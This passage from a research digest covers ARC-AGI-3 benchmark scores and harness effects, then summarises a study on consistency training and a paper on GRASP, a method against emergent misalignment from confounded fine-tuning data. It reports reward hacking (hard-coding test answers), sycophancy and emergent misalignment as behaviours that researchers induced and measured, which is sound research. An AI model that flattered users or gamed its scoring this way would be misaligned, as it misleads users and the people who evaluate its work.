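where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A rising score can therefore mean that models solve more levels, or that they waste fewer moves on levels they could already solve.

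Even so, the rise was very large.

| Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives Astra a score of 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a different harness (the software that connects a model to the game). The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, both on the Standard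 harness.

Memory settings can considerably change a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score with those settings as 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, whereas OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two figures may also differ in something besides the settings.

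François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any user can switch on. Astra's 99.9% is therefore evidence of what the whole system can do, but the Standard score is the right measure of progress between models.

Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, which is hard to explain if language models can only repeat close copies of their training examples. But new games can belong to a familiar type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, and suggests that training on similar puzzles could have contributed to its score. ARC Prize attributes the score to better reasoning.

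On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern would fit training on the genre, though the test results aren't enough to determine what data Anthropic used. Astra came out later than Opus 5, so the same question applies to it. A developer can widen the training distribution until it covers a new test, which is real progress for users but doesn't show that performance no longer depends on the data.

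### Training a model on its own outputs

Some methods for training language models after pretraining use the model's own answers instead of human labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tests seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. Five generate pseudo-labels, for example by sampling three answers and keeping the one to which the model gives the highest probability. The other two train the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue, one by matching the model's outputs and the other by matching its internal activations.

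The researchers began by fine-tuning seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults.

- Spurious correlation: the model links a restaurant's rating to whether a review mentions the ambience. The test reverses the link.
- Sycophancy: the model confirms users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems after training only on cases where the user was right.
- Reward hacking: the model exploits flaws in how someone scores its work, for example by hard-coding the answers to tests.
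- Emergent misalignment: training on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, makes the model behave harmfully on other topics too.

They then applied a consistency method and measured the fault again, in 602 runs altogether. The table's last two columns give the average change in how often the fault occurred, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Fault | Runs in which label generation reduced it | Matching activations (points) | Matching outputs (points) |
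|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |

Label generation had no systematic effect on spurious correlations. They became rarer in half the runs, and the average change for each method was under 4 points. A model that relies on mentions of ambience can use the same shortcut when it labels new reviews, much as pseudo-labels can reinforce an image classifier's errors. Of the two other methods, one increased spurious correlations and the other reduced them, but neither result was statistically significant.

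Africa and Mani suggest that consistency suppresses faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that stay the same. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts at reward hacking took many forms. But consistency isn't the only cause, since training on a single answer per prompt, with no selection, also reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and did not increase sycophancy. The drop in reward hacking may come from training on self-generated text in general, while choosing among answers or revising them makes sycophancy worse.

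Sycophancy increased mainly in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In the Llama 3.1 models, it rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and barely changed in the instruction-tuned versions. Reducing one fault also did not make a model safe overall. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.

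The researchers induced all four faults by fine-tuning, so faults that arise naturally may respond differently. They ran each condition only once on the 70-billion-parameter models, and many of the measurements relied on other language models as judges.

### When the fine-tuning data carry a second lesson

Developers can introduce such faults without meaning to. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* attributes emergent misalignment to confounded data. The way someone builds a dataset determines both the task it teaches and how the examples perform that task. In one dataset from earlier work by Betley and colleagues, a language model had written insecure code while playing a malicious programmer who hides the flaws. Fine-tuning on this code also made models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when the same code came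 with an educational purpose.

The paper treats a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a mixture over the personas $p$ it might adopt:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning raises the probability that a model adopts a malicious persona on ordinary questions from 0.1% to 20%, and that this persona answers harmfully 90% of the time. Harmful answers from the persona then rise from about 0.1% to 18% of all answers to those questions, even though the fine-tuning data contained only code. Broad pretraining doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the persona during pretraining and fine-tuning made it more likely.

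The proposed remedy, GRASP, needs no labels for the unwanted trait. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the strongest direction, $uv^\top$, in each matrix of weight changes. It then starts again from the pretrained model and removes that direction from every gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top.$$

If a gradient had only two components, 3 in the unwanted direction and 4 in another, GRASP would keep only the 4. The model retains whatever it learned about the trait in pretraining, but fine-tuning can't add to it in that direction. With the insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance. With bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. In a third test, fine-tuning on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit shifted a model's political leaning on other topics,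 and GRASP more than halved the shift.

These results cover three datasets, and the method's guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The unwanted trait must take the same form in every example while the task varies, and the pretrained model must assign a low probability to the two occurring together. If the pretraining data already contain the same correlation, the last condition fails, and the strongest direction may represent the task rather than the trait. A developer therefore has to inspect what the method has found before removing it.
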